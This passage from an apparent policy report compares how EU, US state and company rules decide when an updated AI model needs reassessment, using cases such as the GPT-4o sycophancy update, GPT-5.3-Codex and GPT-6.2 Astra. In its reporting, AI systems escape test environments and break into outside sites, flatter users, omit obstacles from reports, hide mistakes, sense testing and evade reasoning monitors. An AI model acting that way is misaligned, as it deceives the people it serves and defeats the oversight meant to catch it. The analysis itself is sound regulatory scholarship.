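| Loss of control | 30 | 30 | Hides its mistakes more often | Probably not |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 41 | None | Yes |

The hacking score has passed 55, which meets one of the listed conditions. The developer must complete a full assessment and update its Model Report before it releases version 1.1. It can reuse its January analysis of weapons and manipulation, and needs outside evaluators only for hacking and loss of control. The loss-of-control score has not changed, but the model now hides more of its mistakes, which a company relying on the benchmark alone would miss.

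Now suppose version 1.1 scores only 50 on hacking and is as honest as version 1. The 2-point gain is larger than the margin of error, but the developer could reasonably treat it as minor. Version 1.1 is then similarly safe for all four risks. Nothing has materially undermined the January justification, so the developer can release the update without a new report. It can also skip the report otherwise due in July.

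A developer that relies on the Appendix 2 exception must justify doing so in the Model Report, but the exception also means it does not have to update that report. The AI Office might therefore see the justification only if it asks for it.

Small gains cannot easily accumulate through such comparisons. Version 1.1 has not had a full assessment, so it can't become the reference model for version 1.2. If the next two versions score 52 and 54 on hacking, the developer must compare both with the original 48, and the difference becomes harder to call minor. The protection is weaker if each version gets a full assessment, because a version can then become the new reference model. It can do so without any outside testing, since similarly safe models are exempt from it.

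A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone discovers that its safeguards are easy to defeat. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. Companies often replace models sooner than that, so they may never do some of this work.

### How the AI Office can check a company's judgment

The AI Office does not receive a notice each time a company decides that an update is too small for a new report. But Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and provide them on request. A decision that a substantial update needs no reassessment presumably counts as one. Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release. If a company follows these rules, the AI Office should not face the gaps in records that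 could hamper an auditor in Illinois.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Under the Act, the AI Office can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), and require corrective measures (Article 93), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Article 101 provides for fines. For older models, enforcement begins only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

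The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The higher figure applies, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market. When a journalist asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

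If a company wrongly treated an update as minor, the AI Office could ask for its reasoning, test both versions itself, and require new safeguards. California's Attorney General can do much less without going to court. The AI Office would first have to notice the update and suspect that it mattered, and the Code's six-monthly reports and changelogs should help it do both.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to read Model Report updates closely. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Agence Europe reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission has since announced 38 more people for the AI Office, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. If ten companies each released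 a model every ten weeks and updated a Model Report with every release, the AI Office would receive about 50 updates a year. Each update would contain all the relevant test results and at least five sample outputs from every relevant test.

### First requests and possible investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler found the regulator very cooperative before August, but says it now expects companies to have their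 documentation ready.

The AI Office has since focused on two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's Claude models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On October 9, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

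In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions are close to those raised under Measure 7.6. A serious incident is grounds for updating a Model Report, and if a model is harder to monitor, a safety justification that relied on monitoring may no longer hold.

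The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, the Commission's public position was that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. No fine under these rules is publicly known.

The outcome of these cases may depend on whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption could put testing outside the AI Office's authority. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

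Where an incident happened may matter less for reassessment. Under the Code, a serious incident involving a "similar" model, one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, is a reason to re-examine a model already on sale. If the models that escaped were similar to ones that OpenAI and Anthropic were selling in Europe, both companies had to consider whether their justifications for those models still held. Such disclosures had already led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk, which suggests that a justification written before them needed at least a review. Model Reports are not normally public, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company updated one.

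### Objections to the Code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta has a point about the level of detail, since the Act does not mention six-monthly reports, sample outputs or a 15-day grace period for paperwork. But the Code is only one way to comply with the Act, and Paul Weiss notes that the Code's stated purpose is to guide companies "without creating new" obligations. A company that dislikes the Code's triggers can propose others, but it has to persuade the AI Office that they are good enough.

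Civil society groups have mostly worried about enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Their criticism applies to Measure 7.6 because the AI Office can read a company's argument that an update changed little, but must rely on the company's measurements unless it runs its own tests. After the Hugging Face incident, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高.

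The Code's drafters foresaw some of these problems. In their July 2025 statement, they backed a proposal for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, more than twice the number that Agence Europe later reported. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which the AI Office has since opened. It could help with decisions about updates, because employees know what changed.

The drafters wrote the chapter for a handful of companies at the frontier, and they were also concerned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to narrow the scope and to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years. On that schedule, the first review would be around July 2027.

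## Contested releases tested against each trigger

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and withdrew it within days. None of the triggers in the laws and frameworks would clearly have required a reassessment, because the update changed the model's behavior, not its capabilities. Other releases raise different problems. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, without a system card. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released point upgrades to leading models. The section ends with a hypothetical model that gets new tools and more computing power but keeps the same weights.

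The two April 2025 releases came before SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, so what those rules would have required is hypothetical. The effect of applying one company's framework to another company's model is also hypothetical.

### GPT-4o: an update that changed behaviour

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It acknowledges that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence.

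The company had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Its safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help. It also ran some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers commented that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good scores and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

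The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported OpenAI's initial explanation, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. The fuller account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Small changes can add up within a single update as well as across several. OpenAI tested the combined model but lacked a test for the behaviour that had changed, so comparing the model with a different earlier version would not have helped.

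Triggers based on capability would not have applied. Google DeepMind requires a capability gain before it repeats a full assessment, and Anthropic requires one before it publishes an extra analysis of a public model. Anthropic's old rule required a comprehensive assessment after at most six months of post-training. If OpenAI had followed that rule, and had last tested GPT-4o thoroughly at its launch in May 2024, it would have had to do a comprehensive assessment by about November. But the assessment was designed to find dangerous capabilities, so it would probably have missed the sycophancy.

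The EU's Code of Practice covers changes in a model's propensities, and signatories must consider the risk of harmful manipulation. A model that urges angry people to act on impulse arguably increases that risk, although OpenAI could answer that flattery without a goal is not manipulation. The AI Office could cite the testers' comments as "reasonable grounds" to doubt the earlier safety justification. The comments would be fairly weak grounds for a weeks-long assessment, but they could justify a quick sycophancy test.

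Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to decide whether it had "substantially modified" GPT-4o, if the model exceeded the law's computing threshold. Even if a report was due, it might not have helped users much, because large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and sycophancy would rarely meet the law's definition of such a risk.

A six-monthly review would have come too late, since the episode lasted less than a week. OpenAI caught the problem by monitoring the model after release, which the Code also requires. The Sunday night fix was also a change to a released model, and a rule requiring a full assessment before every change would have delayed it. The Code avoids this delay by requiring a full assessment only when a change weakens the safety justification.

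OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

OpenAI later followed through on at least some of this. It updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to respond better to people in distress, and described the update in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI listed mental health and emotional reliance among its standard pre-release tests. SB 53 requires a report by the time of release, so the October addendum, published 24 days after the update, would have been late if the Act had been in force and the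 update had counted as a substantial modification.

### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family on April 14, 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), it outperformed some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not release a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

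Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its standards. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, published in May, gives the company's fuller defence. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 did not need the same safety reporting as more capable models because, although it was better and faster than GPT-4o, it added no new types of input or output and no new ways of interacting with the model.

This is a reasonable way to decide where to focus testing time. If a company has already assessed a stronger model, a weaker one is unlikely to have new dangerous capabilities. The argument applies much less to safeguards, which can get worse while capability stays below the frontier. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding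 such problems, and the ratio alone does not show how serious they are. A rise from 1% to 3% would matter less than one from 20% to 60%. But OpenAI published no system card, so the public had no OpenAI figures to compare with SplxAI's.

The state laws also define "frontier" differently. OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.1 with more capable models, while California and New York apply a fixed threshold to the number of operations used in training. OpenAI's defence would therefore fail in California unless GPT-4.1's operation count did not exceed that threshold.

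Assuming GPT-4.1 was above the threshold, OpenAI would have to produce a report if it was a new model. If OpenAI instead treated it as a version of GPT-4o, a report would be required only if the changes were substantial under OpenAI's own test. SB 53 does not explain how to tell a new model from a new version of an old one, and although a new name suggests a new model, the developer chooses the name.

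OpenAI's argument would succeed almost as stated under Anthropic's current trigger, which applies only to a public model that is significantly more capable than all those already analysed. The EU Code is stricter. A company that claims lighter duties on the ground that its model is "similarly safe or safer" must also know of no difference in safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. If SplxAI's result held up for requests about weapons or hacking, OpenAI would struggle to meet that condition.

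OpenAI now documents smaller releases more thoroughly. In October 2026, it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* for GPT-6.1 Terra, with results on jailbreaks, hallucinations, health and alignment. The October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had its own document with many of the same tests, including OpenAI's repeated attempts to break the safeguards over several turns of conversation.

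### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over the meaning of a framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, because the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three hacking tests.

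The results show that whether a change counts as material can depend heavily on the test and the baseline. Irregular is a security company that tested the model before release, and Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: simulated network attacks | 47% | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
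| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Apollo: sabotage, best of ten attempts (maximum 1.00) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's test, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI considered a clear step up. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found the new model "materially similar" to both GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2. On Irregular's network attack tests, it scored 18 points above GPT-5.2-Codex but 14 points below GPT-5.2. Irregular did not run all the models with the same supporting software, which may explain part of the difference.

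The 47% figure for GPT-5.2 counts four scenarios as failures because OpenAI gives no GPT-5.2 result for them. On the other 11, GPT-5.2 solved 7 (64%), GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8 and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10, so the new model still comes out ahead.

A developer whose test for modified models relied on Irregular's results could have called the update minor. OpenAI's own results suggested it was not, and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards. Apollo's finding is more relevant to the EU Code's trigger, because Apollo warned that the gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". If OpenAI had accepted the earlier model's risk because that model was poor at sabotage, it would have had to reconsider that decision.

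OpenAI did reassess GPT-5.3-Codex, and the complaint concerned the safeguards it had to apply afterwards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project accused the company of ignoring its own Preparedness Framework by releasing the model without special safeguards against deception and sabotage. The group read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so such a violation would also break the law.

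OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model has strong hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. This makes some sense as a safety policy, because a model that loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. But OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the new model's system card, when it already needed the narrower reading to show that it had complied.

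Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the original wording clear. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler agreed. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the complainant, so this is partly its own account.

OpenAI's defence also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based this conclusion on substitute tests and expert judgment, because the company had no robust test for such autonomy. The evidence was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular found that the model consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across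 the stages of a long attack, and the model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios.

The uncertainty matters because OpenAI treated hacking and autonomy differently. It applied safeguards for hacking because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, but it did not apply the disputed safeguards for autonomy even though it lacked a reliable test. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it acknowledged that this happened after the fact and would not have been adequate protection under the framework. It could reasonably reply that the monitoring suggested the model had little tendency to misbehave.

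SB 53 does not settle which reading applies. The Attorney General could argue that a published framework means what an ordinary reader would take it to mean, since the public can rely only on the text. OpenAI could argue that its own understanding deserves weight because it wrote the document voluntarily. The first argument seems stronger under a transparency law, because publishing a framework in advance would achieve little if the developer could decide after a release what it meant.

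OpenAI's explanation also raises the question of whether the words "in conjunction with" materially modified the framework or only clarified it. SB 53 required a new version and a justification within 30 days only if they materially modified it. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions, but does not appear to have published one since.

New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" might have exposed the ambiguity earlier. In Illinois, an auditor would have to choose an interpretation before deciding whether the company "substantially complied", so someone outside the company would examine the question without a lawsuit, though only after the release.

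California's Attorney General told Nolan that the office could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public outcome seems to have followed by early December 2026. Mission Local reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation of the summer's OpenAI hacking incident, which is a separate matter.

That incident led to a similar argument over the framework. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the Midas Project's founder as saying the model involved appeared to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above High. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would meet the Critical safeguards before continuing development. OpenAI assigned the rating, although outsiders could apply the published definition themselves.

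A clear numerical limit can also be disputed if developers disagree about which models it covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the honesty test MASK. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

Companies have a strong incentive to adopt the convenient reading. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Companies would face the same pressure to find that an update was too small to report.

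### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2: two point releases

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work. It cost less than a third as much to run on both tests.

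The models' behaviour also changed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the system card's finding that Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

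OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-6.2, whereas GPT-6.1 Terra had received only an addendum three weeks earlier. The new card covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and includes separate OpenAI tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. According to EconoTimes, both GPT-6.2 models received a Critical rating for cybersecurity and a High rating for biology and chemistry.

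The company also added or commissioned new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) picks out several that Turner had not seen before. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished biology experiments from seven academics. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete alone. New tests can reveal risks that old ones miss, but they show how much a model has changed only if the developer also runs them on the previous version.

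OpenAI's own rules required most of this work. Its Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model". In California, if Astra exceeds the computing threshold, that phrase would also make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that Astra was only a slightly modified version of an older model. OpenAI doesn't need to make that argument now, because it published a system card anyway.

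The other triggers leave more room for judgment. Under the EU Code, whether reassessment is required depends on how OpenAI justified the risks of GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI relied heavily on monitors, the new model's ability to evade some of them could materially undermine that justification. Under Google DeepMind's rule, the gains on professional and scientific work would probably meet the first condition. The second condition depends on whether those gains threaten the safety case.

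GPT-6.2 Sol also raises the question of which earlier model to use as the baseline. Newsroom America reported that it outscored GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, on one test at about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI could compare GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol and find a large gain, or with GPT-6 Astra and find a much smaller one overall. The comparison with Astra is useful for deciding whether the new model has dangerous new capabilities, but less so for deciding whether many more people can now afford dangerous capabilities.

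Anthropic's upgrade, Claude Fable 5.2, came out eight days before GPT-6.2. The distinction between a full card and an addendum matters less at Anthropic, because each of its system cards amends the latest Risk Report. More testing would not fully answer Mowshowitz's objection that the biology threshold is unclear, since readers would still not know which result should change the company's decision.

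Fable 5.2 met Anthropic's own trigger if the company considered it significantly more capable than every model it had already analysed. It would meet the EU Code's trigger if its capability gains, or any changes in behaviour and access, undermined the earlier justification. A model could meet Anthropic's trigger but not the Code's, for example if it became better at many ordinary tasks while its dangerous abilities and safeguards stayed the same.

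Both upgrades also cost 80% as much per unit of text as their predecessors (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). None of the triggers includes price, although a lower price lets users run a model more often or for longer. A user with a fixed budget who pays a third as much per task can make three attempts instead of one.

### An invented case: new tools and ten times the computing

Suppose a developer assessed a model in January and accepted the hacking risk because the model succeeded in fewer than 25% of simulated attacks. The developer does not train the model further, but in March gives it a web browser, a way to run code, and ten times as much inference computing for each task.

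In January, the model succeeded in 5% of single attempts. Suppose the new tools raise this to 10%, and the model uses the extra computing to make ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new tools | 5% | 40% |
| With the new tools | 10% | 65% |

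The model goes from 5% to 65% without any change to its weights. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. But even at 30%, the January justification would no longer hold.

A trigger based on the number of training operations would not apply to this change. SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts might not cover it either, because it is unclear whether new tools alone create a new "version" of a model. In practice, whether the model must be reassessed would probably depend on the developer's published test.

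The EU Code applies most clearly. It lists new tools and more inference computing as changes that can undermine a safety justification, and the developer's own 25% limit has failed here. The developer would have to complete a full assessment and update its Model Report before releasing the change. OpenAI's framework also covers new uses and integrations that materially increase risk, but OpenAI could miss the increase if it skipped its optional lighter tests.

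Anthropic would have to decide whether an unchanged model with better tools counts as a "significantly more capable" model, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it counts as a later version at all. Neither answer is obvious from the text.

Better testing in January could have reduced the problem. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated network attacks, it gave the model 16 attempts at each scenario and counted one success as a pass. On that measure, the invented model would have scored about 56% in January, above the 25% limit. The developer would have needed a different justification from the start, and the extra attempts in March would have changed much less, though the developer would still have needed to consider the new tools.

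A dispute over Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 was close to this case. Gallagher reported that the updated reasoning mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said Google had also run more safety tests before launch.

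A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That is plausible, but the score does not prove it, because extra inference compute can also produce large gains on puzzles. Google's first answer implies that the same model had become much better at a difficult test, while Gallagher's inference implies that users had a new model for a week before Google published a card for it. Either way, the score had more than doubled, which was a good reason to check whether the old assessment still held.

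### The cases compared

The table below assumes that each model is large enough for the relevant law to cover it and that today's rules applied to the 2025 releases. "Depends" means the answer depends on the developer's judgment. The entries for the states show whether a release requires a published report, and those for Anthropic show whether it requires a published analysis between Risk Reports. The other columns show whether it requires a new assessment.

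The result is the same for every case under the three state laws, because developers decide what counts as a new version and when its changes are substantial. Results under OpenAI's framework are more definite for the leading models, since it covers every frontier release regardless of how much has changed. GPT-5.3-Codex also has definite results under the EU Code and Google DeepMind's rule. It reached a danger threshold that earlier versions had not, so a safety case based on staying below that threshold could no longer hold. The EU's test for systems applies to none of these cases because none involves a high-risk use.

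| Case | California, New York, Illinois | EU: modified high-risk system | EU Code: full assessment | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Depends | Not required | Depends | Not required | Depends | Not required |
| GPT-4.1 | Depends | Not required | Depends | Not required, on OpenAI's account | Depends | Depends |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Depends | Not required | Required | Depends | Required | Required |
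| GPT-6.2 Astra | Depends | Not required | Depends | Depends | Required | Depends |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Depends | Not required | Depends | Depends | Required | Depends |
| Invented case | Depends | Not required | Required | Depends | Depends | Depends |
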